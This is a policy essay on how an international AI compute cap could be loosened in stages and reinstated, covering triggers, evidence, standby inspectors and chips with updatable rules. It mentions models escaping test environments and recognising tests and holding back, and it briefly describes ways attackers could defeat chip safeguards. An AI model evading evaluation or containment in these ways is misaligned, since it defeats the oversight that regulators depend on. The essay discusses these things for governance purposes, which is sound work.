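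Capability doesn't fall, so the two-threshold rule needs an adjustment when capability is the indicator. Once developers know how to build a 15-hour model, the reading will never return to ten hours. Raising M still allows the restriction to loosen. If researchers show that safeguards can handle models with an 80-hour horizon, the trigger moves to 40 hours and the loosening level to 20, and the cap can rise again. Relaxation then follows progress in safety, which was the purpose of the restriction. The rule works without this adjustment for indicators that can fall, such as the share of test attacks that get past a model's safeguards.

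### Why there is no agreed indicator

Tadepalli notes that leading AI developers have no common measure even of how far AI has automated AI research, and that each reports different statistics. The available measures also show different trends over the same period. Time horizons have grown exponentially, while Epoch AI's capability index has risen linearly, by 14 points a year. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that OpenAI's data on real work show task lengths growing far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart imply. Anthropic staff polled on Slack thought the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence and found a twofold acceleration for the company as a whole.

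METR has proposed another measure, the *expenditure horizon*: the budget below which an AI agent improves a piece of software more cheaply than a human would. In the first trial, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, six models worked on speeding up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already optimised heavily. Their horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, and the apparent progress of two models was only random noise. The expenditure horizon measures something closer to useful research than a benchmark score does, but it has been tried on only one task so far.

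States could use several indicators, letting any one trigger a tighter cap but requiring all to be below their lower thresholds before the cap rises. The drawback is more false alarms. If five independent indicators each have a 5% chance of a false alarm per stage, the chance of at least one is 23% per stage and 79% over six stages. The plan's drafters should expect at least one unnecessary stop and tell governments so beforehand.

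### What an incident-free stage proves

Suppose the cap has stayed at one level for a year without a serious incident. If every month carries the same independent chance p of a serious incident, the probability of 12 clean months is (1 − p)¹², which falls below 5% only when p exceeds about 22%. At the usual 95% confidence level, a clean year therefore rules out only monthly risks above about 22%. A monthly risk of 22% means about a 95% chance of at least one incident a year. A clean six-month stage rules out only monthly risks above about 39%.

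The states would need about 300 clean years to show in this way that the yearly risk is below 1%, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%.

The real risk may be far lower than these bounds, which show only what a lack of reported incidents can rule out when the states have no other evidence. Clean months also don't add up from one stage to the next, because each step introduces stronger models. Counting many sites doesn't solve the problem either, because a clean year at 100 facilities bounds the risk at each one to 3%, but the chance of an incident somewhere among them could still be 95%. The facilities also may not be independent. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, warn that when many systems share one underlying model, their failures tend to be correlated.

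Reports of near misses, events that could have become serious but did not, give evidence much sooner. Suppose one near miss in 100 would have become a serious incident with worse luck. A serious risk of 1% a year then corresponds to about one near miss a year, so three years without a near miss would be enough to establish the bound, instead of 300 years without a serious incident. But this calculation depends on a ratio that nobody has measured for AI, and the ratio could be badly wrong for a system that behaves well until it has an opportunity to do great harm. A fall in reports may also mean that companies have stopped reporting, so regulators should reward prompt reports and punish concealment.

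Evaluations are faster still and may take only days. If testers make 300 independent attempts to get past a safeguard and all fail, they can bound the success rate at about 1% per attempt. The bound applies only to attempts like theirs, and real attackers may be more inventive or more numerous. Even at a success rate of one in 1,000, someone who can try 10,000 times will probably get through.

A safety case has to connect these pieces and state the assumptions it makes in doing so, for example that near misses precede serious incidents, or that a model doesn't recognise when it is being tested. Each assumption can then serve as a trigger for reversal, because if it turns out to be false, the argument for the last relaxation no longer holds.

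### Reviews, event triggers and automatic rules

States can start a reconsideration on a fixed date, after a defined event, or when a number crosses a line.

Calendar reviews are the easiest to agree on and guarantee that somebody looks at the evidence, but they are slow. If the indicator doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between yearly reviews. Developers can also manipulate a review with a known date by holding back a worrying model until it is over. Finke adds that an expiry date helps interest groups organise their pressure on governments, and a review date would do the same.

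Event triggers are much quicker. An undeclared data centre, stolen weights or a model that escapes its test environment can start a review the same day. But, as with the reporting rule NIH set for EcoHealth, the first people to learn of the event are often those who would lose most by reporting it. If a trigger is written in general terms, people can also dispute whether the event has happened. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks, based on METR's findings and the policy's wording, that Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. She is quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter thezvi (RSI is recursive self-improvement). An outside body should have the authority to declare that a trigger has occurred.

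Automatic rules remove that argument but depend entirely on the number that triggers them. Epoch AI notes that developers can tune models to score well on benchmarks without making them equally better at real work. Under a cap, a developer could instead tune a model to score badly. Companies may also keep their strongest models out of the measurement. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers public models, but it can take some time to add a new release and skips some altogether. thezvi notes that the recent acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. A trigger should therefore apply to every model above a given size from the end of its training, whether or not the developer plans to release it.

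The most dangerous failure is harder to notice. Once a test becomes too easy, it stops registering improvement, so a rule that loosens the cap when the indicator is stable will loosen it just as the models become too capable for the test to measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even its expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated. The rule should therefore specify when an indicator expires, for example once a model solves 80% of the tasks, and freeze the cap until evaluators have a harder test. Missing data should also freeze the cap. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful before the report was published, to avoid helping competitors. Other governments would be unlikely to raise a cap based on findings they could not inspect.

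Existing rules mostly leave these choices open. Kolt and colleagues found that none of four prominent frameworks, including the EU AI Act and China's interim measures on generative AI, specifies what information should lead to a change. They partly defend this, because a detailed rule cannot anticipate everything. But they also argue that when harm can spread quickly, the damage from delay multiplies while the drawbacks of acting early only add up, and that regulators should sometimes act on interim test results before the final ones arrive. This is a good reason to accept more false alarms when tightening, but not to loosen on incomplete evidence. It therefore again favours the split suggested by the pandemic, in which measures tighten automatically but loosen only after human judgement. Reviews on fixed dates would keep governments from putting those judgements off.

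### A cap that follows the regulator's beliefs

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) gives a more formal argument for moving a limit as evidence comes in. In its model, a developer keeps raising the level of a technology, such as the FLOP used in training, and privately learns along the way whether the technology is beneficial or harmful. The regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn or how quickly, so it looks for the rule that gives the best result in the worst case.

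If the regulator's own beliefs are fixed, that rule is a one-off fee plus a hard quota, with no extra charge for further development below the quota. A developer who gets bad news then stops voluntarily, and the regulator would want to stop too, because the developer is always the more eager of the two. After good news, the developer may be optimistic enough to continue when the regulator, knowing the same facts, would not. No schedule of charges reliably distinguishes this case from one in which both would continue, so the quota stops the developer however confident it is.

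Without a hard limit, the regulator's losses in the model can be unlimited. In the worst case, disaster is possible but hasn't happened, and the developer grows a little more optimistic after each safe step and continues. This is the same mistake as treating a year without incidents as proof of safety.

When the regulator also learns, the best rule is an *adaptive quota*, which expands as the regulator becomes more confident that the technology is safe and contracts as it becomes more worried. The quota must respond only to the regulator's own beliefs, so a developer's assurances should not change it unless they come with evidence the regulator can check.

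An example with invented payoffs shows how much confidence a larger quota can require. Suppose the benefits of a safe technology grow in proportion to its level, the harm from an unsafe one grows with the square of the level, and the regulator expects to learn nothing further. The best quota is then proportional to the odds that the technology is safe. A regulator who is 80% confident puts those odds at four to one. If its confidence falls to 50%, the quota drops to a quarter of its previous size. Its confidence would have to rise from 80% to about 93% to justify one 3.2-fold step, and to 99.95%, or odds of 2,000 to one, to justify the full 500-fold increase. The regulator would need less confidence if harm grew more slowly with scale.

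Several assumptions carry this result:

- Development is irreversible, so tightening brings forward the point where the developer must stop and doesn't undo what it has already built.
- The developer knows everything the regulator knows, and at every level of belief wants to go at least as far.
- The regulator cannot make the charges depend on whether the technology later proves harmful.
- There is one developer, so a rival who might overtake it, or steal its work, plays no part.

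The first two fit frontier AI well, although inspectors who compare several companies might know things that no single company knows. The last is the weakest, because a government worried about a foreign competitor may keep its quota too high. The model also assumes that the quota takes effect at once, and in practice the regulator should subtract a margin for delay, as in the formula above. Even so, the result addresses the complaint that changing a cap creates arbitrary uncertainty, because never changing the cap would also be a mistake if the regulator is learning something.

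### How far back should a reversal go?

Restoring the previous cap often doesn't restore the previous limit on capability, because efficiency improves in the meantime. Suppose the states raise the cap from 10²⁵ to 3.2 × 10²⁵ and a trigger goes off a year later. If efficiency has tripled by then, a run at the old cap of 10²⁵ can achieve almost as much as the higher cap allowed at the start of the stage. To return to the capability permitted before the increase, the states have to lower the cap to about 3.3 × 10²⁴, two steps below the raised cap. Reinstatement clauses should name the level of capability to restore, or require at least one extra step down for each year of efficiency gains.

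A reversal need not apply to every laboratory. If a model escapes because one laboratory configured its network badly, inspectors can stop that laboratory and check the others for the same fault. If the escape shows that models of that size can defeat standard containment, every laboratory has the problem, and the states should lower the cap for all of them. When the states cannot yet tell what caused the escape, they should lower the cap for everyone for a short fixed period, since a halted training run can resume from its last saved copy.

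Developers could also use the output of models trained during the failed stage to train smaller ones that fit under the lower cap, and recover much of the capability the states meant to withdraw. The order that lowers the cap should therefore ban training on the larger models' output. If the larger models are themselves dangerous, the order should also restrict who may run them.

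## What must be kept in place so that restrictions can return?

An order to lower a compute cap works only if officials can find the data centres it covers, see what the chips there are running and stop any run above the new limit. The staff and equipment for this cost money every year, even when they go unused, so governments are most tempted to cut this standby capacity when a wind-down is going well.

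### What decays, and how fast

Nobody has yet reinstated an international limit on AI, so the rebuilding times below come from the nearest cases or are rough estimates.

| What is needed | How it decays | Time to rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| A legal power to restrict | It expires, or legislators remove it once the danger seems past | Weeks in a panic; over two years for the lapsed US chemical plant programme |
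| A register of chips and data centres | Owners buy, move and resell chips | Probably months, or longer if owners hide some |
| Monitoring equipment | New chips arrive without it, and attackers learn its weaknesses | Perhaps months for software; 3.7 to 7.9 years for features built into chips |
| Evaluators with access to models | Companies withdraw access, and tests become too easy | Weeks to restore access; months to build harder tests |
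| Incident reports | Companies stop recording events | Weeks for a new duty to report; the missing records are gone for good |
| Trained staff | People leave or lose touch with current models | Years |
| Rehearsed procedures | Contacts and computer systems change | Months, for a round of exercises and repairs |

The chip register probably goes out of date fastest. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power of the world's installed Nvidia chips grows about 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, a register last updated a year ago would cover at most 43% of today's computing power, and some of its chips would have moved. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposes that states report the amount and location of their large concentrations of advanced hardware and let inspectors look for undeclared sites. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security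 Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, would also register chip factories. Registering factories is a better starting point because there are few of them and every new chip has to come from one.

Legal powers can end suddenly, either by expiring or through a deliberate repeal like the one that stopped the Fed from reopening its 2020 programmes. Incident reporting is easier to restore, but a lapse leaves a permanent gap in the data. A regulator that brings back the duty to report after a two-year lapse cannot tell whether 30 near misses a month is a rise or a fall.

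### Reserved factories and closed surveys

The European Union pays companies to keep vaccine factories ready for the next pandemic, under a scheme called EU FAB. The call for tenders had a yearly budget of €160 million, according to *EU4Health call to guarantee a fast response to future health emergencies* (2022) from HaDEA, the EU agency that manages the programme. Four contractors with sites in Belgium, Ireland, the Netherlands and Spain reserve enough capacity for 325 million doses a year, according to HaDEA's *Framework contract signed under EU4Health to guarantee a fast response* (2023). If the EU spends the whole budget, it will pay about 49 cents per dose of capacity.

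The contracts require the companies to keep their facilities up to date, train staff and monitor their supply chains, with stockpiles where necessary. The contracts also cover three vaccine technologies, so the EU does not depend on one approach working against an unknown disease. Once the EU recognises a public health emergency, the European Commission decides whether to buy vaccines and activate the network.

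It is still uncertain whether this would work under pressure. The European Commission's *Review of the implementation of the operations* of its health emergency authority, which covers the period to November 2024, notes that the EU had never activated its legal framework for emergency medical supplies. The reserved factories had therefore probably not faced a real test by then. The Commission has since included EU FAB in a training and exercise programme, and in 2026 it planned a pilot, "EU FAB+", to reserve production of protective equipment in the same way.

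Britain ran down its capacity to test for and track COVID-19. The government's plan for living with the virus, published in February 2022, put the cost of testing, tracing and isolation at £15.7 billion for that financial year, including £2 billion in January alone. No government would pay that much to keep the system on standby, and free testing for most people in England ended that April. Random-sample infection surveys were much cheaper and more useful for deciding what to do next, but Imperial College's survey also ended in March 2022, and the Office for National Statistics published the last regular results from its own in March 2023.

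Eight months later the government wanted the information again, so a smaller winter study, with up to 200,000 participants, ran from November 2023 to March 2024. The statisticians could start fairly quickly because they recruited from the earlier survey's participants. Keeping a list of willing participants costs almost nothing, and this one probably saved months.

A government could pay independent AI evaluators to stay ready, as the EU pays vaccine makers. For a yearly fee, an evaluator would keep a set number of trained staff with security clearances, reserve computing power, and promise to start work within, say, 48 hours of a request. The contract should include paid exercises so that the government can test the evaluator's readiness before an emergency.

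### How soon could the United States test a nuclear weapon?

The United States stopped nuclear explosive testing in September 1992, and President Clinton then ordered the weapons laboratories to stay able to resume within two to three years. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the laboratories, said in its plan for the 2018 financial year that a simple test would take six to ten months to prepare, a fully instrumented test of an existing weapon 24 to 36 months, and a test to develop a new capability 60 months.

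The difference comes mostly from how much the testers want to learn. The shortest time also assumes that the government waives some of its usual procedures. An AI agreement should likewise state separate lead times for a crude measure and a well-founded one. Inspectors might be able to halt every large training run within a day, but need three months to establish which runs are dangerous. Governments that know only the three-month figure may think they have no quick option, while those that know only the one-day figure may expect a precise answer that nobody can give them.

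A stated lead time can also be wrong. In 2002 the Department of Energy's inspector general warned that the ability to conduct a nuclear test within the required period was at risk, partly because experienced people were leaving. Congress then provided roughly $20 million to $25 million a year towards being ready to test within 18 months, a goal the government later dropped.

The laboratories keep some of the skills in use. Since 1997 they have carried out subcritical experiments in Nevada, in which explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The crews prepare equipment underground and collect data, but they do not practise everything a full test would require.

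### Knowledge that documents do not carry

Tacit knowledge is skill that people have but cannot fully write down, such as how to ride a bicycle. It matters in laboratories too. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied scientists who were trying to copy a new type of laser. None succeeded from published papers alone, and those who succeeded had all been in contact with people who already had a working laser.

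Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied this idea to nuclear weapons in a 1995 study based partly on interviews with designers at the American laboratories. Computer models could not fully predict how a weapon would behave, so designers had to judge when to trust them. They learned this judgement by working with experienced colleagues and seeing their predictions tested. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design work stopped for long enough and nobody passed this judgement on, the world would in an important sense have "uninvented" nuclear weapons. A later government could still build them, but would have to reinvent much of the skill.

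They supported this with the history of early weapons programmes. Los Alamos produced a bomb a little over two years after it opened in 1943. The Soviet Union had detailed information from spies but took four years from August 1945. Britain, whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos, took almost six years after deciding to build a bomb in January 1947. The comparison is imperfect because both countries spent much of that time building reactors and making plutonium, but it does show that good information was not enough to copy the bomb quickly.

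The United States has since maintained its existing warheads for three decades without explosive tests, while keeping thousands of people at work on them with steadily better computers and experiments. This does not contradict MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument, which was about what would happen if that work ended.

The United States lost the ability to make Fogbank, a classified material in the W76 warhead, after a plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, stopped producing it in 1989. When the National Nuclear Security Administration needed more for a refurbishment programme that began around 2000, it had few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the resulting problems had cost $69 million and delayed the first refurbished warhead by about a year.

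Better records would not have solved the hardest problem. According to an account from Los Alamos, the new material had defects because modern cleaning methods removed an impurity that the old process had left in one of the ingredients. The impurity turned out to be essential, but the original workers had not known this, so they could not have written it down or taught it to anyone.

AI evaluation depends on similar judgement. When a model fails a test, the evaluator has to decide whether it lacks the ability, was poorly instructed, or recognised the test and held back. Data centre inspectors learn which odd readings come from a faulty cooling system and which suggest a hidden training run. People learn to make these distinctions through practice, even when a manual lists the possibilities.

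These skills also become outdated faster than those of weapons designers, because frontier models keep changing and a warhead built in the 1970s does not. An evaluator who spends two years away will come back to systems that use different tools, work for much longer without help and easily pass the old tests. Keeping the same people employed is therefore not enough unless they also work on current models.

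### How to keep the skills in use

Staff should rotate in overlapping terms, so that every newcomer works beside someone experienced. If a quarter of an inspectorate leaves each year and nobody replaces them, 42% of the original staff remain after three years and 24% after five. The expert committee on recombinant DNA avoided this loss during the wind-down of the rules because it kept finding new work. AI inspectors could spend part of each year at another national institute or a private evaluator. Secondments to AI companies would teach them more about how training works, but the agency would need to bar them from inspecting a recent or likely future employer.

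Exercises are the easiest way to find out whether the rest of the system works. Miotti's draft treaty would require each state to test its emergency plans regularly and show that it could stop a training run before or immediately after the run crossed the limit, or cut off access to a dangerous model. A good exercise would come without warning, start from ambiguous evidence, involve a company that disputes the order, and include at least one facility whose contact details are out of date.

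An exercise in reimposing restrictions should mainly measure the time from the first evidence to the halting of the last chip. This delay determines how far below the tolerable maximum a trigger must be set. States that never run an exercise have to guess the delay, and they will probably guess too low.

A small part of the restriction should also stay in force. For example, states that raise the cap from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP could keep requiring permits for every run above 10²⁴. Most permits would be routine, but staff would keep processing applications, visiting sites and occasionally refusing one. Inspectors could also order one randomly chosen developer each month to pause a real run for an hour. Such a short pause would cost little, and agreeing on compensation in advance would remove most objections. Inspectors would be practising only part of the job, as with the subcritical experiments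 in Nevada, because halting one cooperative developer is much easier than halting all of them during a crisis.

### Can an evaluator lose access to the models?

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests advanced models before release, with developers' voluntary cooperation. The Greek news site Reporter puts its budget at about £66 million a year and says the government allocated it £240 million in 2025. The institute has said it has more than 100 technical staff. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* calls it the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. Even so, its annual budget is about half what the EU budgeted each year to reserve vaccine factories.

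The American equivalent, CAISI, tested Anthropic's safeguards in June 2026. It started with far less money. In 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million for the institute that became CAISI. CAISI's current budget and headcount are less clear.

Funding did not protect the British institute's access to new models. In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the institute until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report described in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Anthropic did not give the institute its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, saying it was available only to a set of US organisations. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this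 was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release and still had early access to some of the most capable models. The American government had a plausible reason for making other countries wait for a model that could attack its systems, since it wanted to secure them first.

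On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request. *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, a Reuters story in The Business Times, repeats that report and adds that spokespersons for President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond. If the report is right, the restriction was in the news for less than three weeks. During that time, Britain could not have tested Mythos 5.1 itself if it had needed to decide whether to bring back a limit on such models. Neither the request nor its reversal seems to have required a change in law, so Britain could lose access again just as easily.

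A legal right to test would make access more secure. The EU AI Act, for example, lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models and demand access to them, including their source code. A developer could still refuse if its home government told it to, and the Commission would have to choose between fining the company and restricting a model that European businesses use. An international agreement should therefore spread testing across several countries and treat any loss of access as a reason to freeze the cap at its current level. A government that wanted a higher cap would have a reason to keep giving foreign evaluators access.

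### Chips with rules that governments can update

Some of the capacity to restore a limit could be built into the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing a second processor beside each AI chip, inside an enclosure that detects tampering. This *guarantee processor* would monitor the data and instructions that enter and leave the chip. It could sign a statement, for example that a model took fewer than a given number of operations to train, without revealing how the developer trained it. It could also block computations that break a set of rules.

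Governments would change the rules through software updates. In the simplest arrangement that Aarne and Petrie describe, a few major states each hold a digital key, and the chip accepts new rules only if every one of those states has signed them. Every update expires after a set period, for example three months. An owner who does not install the next one can no longer use the chip, or can run only the small set of computations that a stricter fallback allows.

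Aarne and Petrie also consider a version in which the rules start very strict and can only become more permissive. After a serious incident, governments might ban all large computations on the new chips, then add exceptions for particular uses as they prove safe. They could allow approved inference first and research later. This resembles a staged wind-down, and it protects chip owners from abusive new restrictions because nobody can ever tighten the rules.

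For the same reason, it rules out reinstatement. If an exception turned out to be a mistake, governments could not withdraw it from chips that had already received it. Aarne and Petrie note that they could not force owners to fix security flaws either. A rule that can only loosen also cannot offset the drift caused by better algorithms.

Expiring permissions suit a reversible wind-down much better. Suppose the United States and China are the only keyholders and agree to allow larger training runs for three months at a time. If an extension needs both signatures, either country can bring back the stricter fallback by not signing. If one signature is enough, either country can keep the looser rules in force against the other's wishes. Requiring both signatures makes reinstatement easy, but it also lets each country extort concessions. A country that had secretly disabled the rules on its own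 chips could refuse to sign and shut down everyone else's chips.

Letting an update expire would be tolerable if the chips had a fallback that still allowed hospitals and businesses to run approved models. Aarne and Petrie think such a fallback would be very difficult to build into early versions. Without it, expiry would switch off the chips entirely, and governments would hesitate to allow that even when they had good reason.

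Developers would also have to wait years for these chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the feature to all leading designs. Older chips would then remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, making the total 3.7 to 7.9 years. If computing power grew more slowly, the old chips would stay useful for longer.

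Quicker versions are less secure:

- Engineers could attach a guarantee processor to existing chips, but an attacker could detach it more easily than one built into the chip.
- Manufacturers could change the firmware, the built-in software that controls a device, so that a chip needs regular authorisation. An attacker with physical access may be able to defeat this by disturbing the voltage at the moment the chip checks whether its firmware is genuine.
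- Ordinary software on the surrounding computers would be the fastest to introduce and the easiest to modify.

Even the full version has limits that better engineering will not remove. The processor can detect that a model is searching for security flaws, but not whether the user means to repair or exploit them. A country that can make its own chips can leave the system by making them without the extra processor. Inspecting a sample of devices works badly against small-scale cheating, and a single compromised device might be enough to steal a powerful model. If inspectors take apart one finished device in 1,000, they have a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised devices, but only a 1% chance if there are ten.

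The proposal therefore cannot replace inspectors and a register during the next few years, but it could make later stages easier to reverse if work started now. Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027, before companies finished the data centres they were planning, but that date now looks very ambitious.

### Would standby powers invite abuse?

A government that can find and switch off every large AI chip can also use that ability against a political opponent, a foreign competitor or a company that has displeased it. Promises about how officials will use a system offer limited protection. Singapore's ministers assured the public that data from its COVID-19 contact-tracing programme would be used only to trace contacts. In January 2021 the government disclosed that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. Parliament then limited this to seven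 kinds of serious crime, but most residents had already joined, relying on the earlier assurance.

Shared keys make abuse harder because no single official or country can act alone, but they also make legitimate action less reliable. Suppose five keyholders each independently have a 90% chance of agreeing to a justified restriction in time and a 10% chance of agreeing to an abusive one.

| Signatures required | Chance that a justified restriction passes | Chance that an abusive one passes |
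|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 99% | 0.9% |
| All five | 59% | 0.001% |

On these figures, three of five is clearly the better rule for emergencies. But real keyholders are not independent. Three allied governments may well agree to disable a fourth's chips, and Aarne and Petrie expect major powers to insist on a veto for that reason. Giving every major power a veto would bring back the problem in the bottom row.

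Auditors can check who used a power, on what evidence and for how long if the system keeps a log nobody can alter. Such audits deter officials who fear exposure, but they do little against a government willing to abuse the power openly, and they cannot undo the harm to a company that loses its chips for a month. Audits should cover exercises and requests for data as well as formal orders, because informal uses are easier to hide. An audit that looked only at orders would have missed the American request about the British institute.

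Narrow scope limits the damage a misused power can do. Aarne and Petrie would apply the rules only to specialised AI chips, never to personal devices, and would always allow small computations. Petrie and colleagues also keep the mechanism that destroys a chip after tampering separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. But the scope will be hard to keep narrow, because smaller collections of chips become dangerous as algorithms improve, which will give governments a legitimate reason to extend the rules to more people. Aarne and Petrie would like to restrict in advance what future rules may contain, but they concede that nobody knows how to express a ban on unfair rules precisely enough for a chip to apply it.

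The standby system is also a target. A hostile state could use the register of data centres to choose what to bomb or hack, and someone who stole enough keys could disable a large part of an economy. Splitting the register between agencies and keeping the keys offline reduce these risks but make a quick response harder.

These dangers vary across the parts of the system. Evaluators, incident reports and a well-protected register give a government information, while remote control over chips gives it direct power over their owners. A country with weak courts or an unstable government could keep the sources of information and give up remote control. Restoring a limit would then take longer, because inspectors would have to go to the data centres and owners could challenge the order in court. But a future government that wanted to misuse the system would also have to send people to carry out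 its orders, and some of them might refuse.
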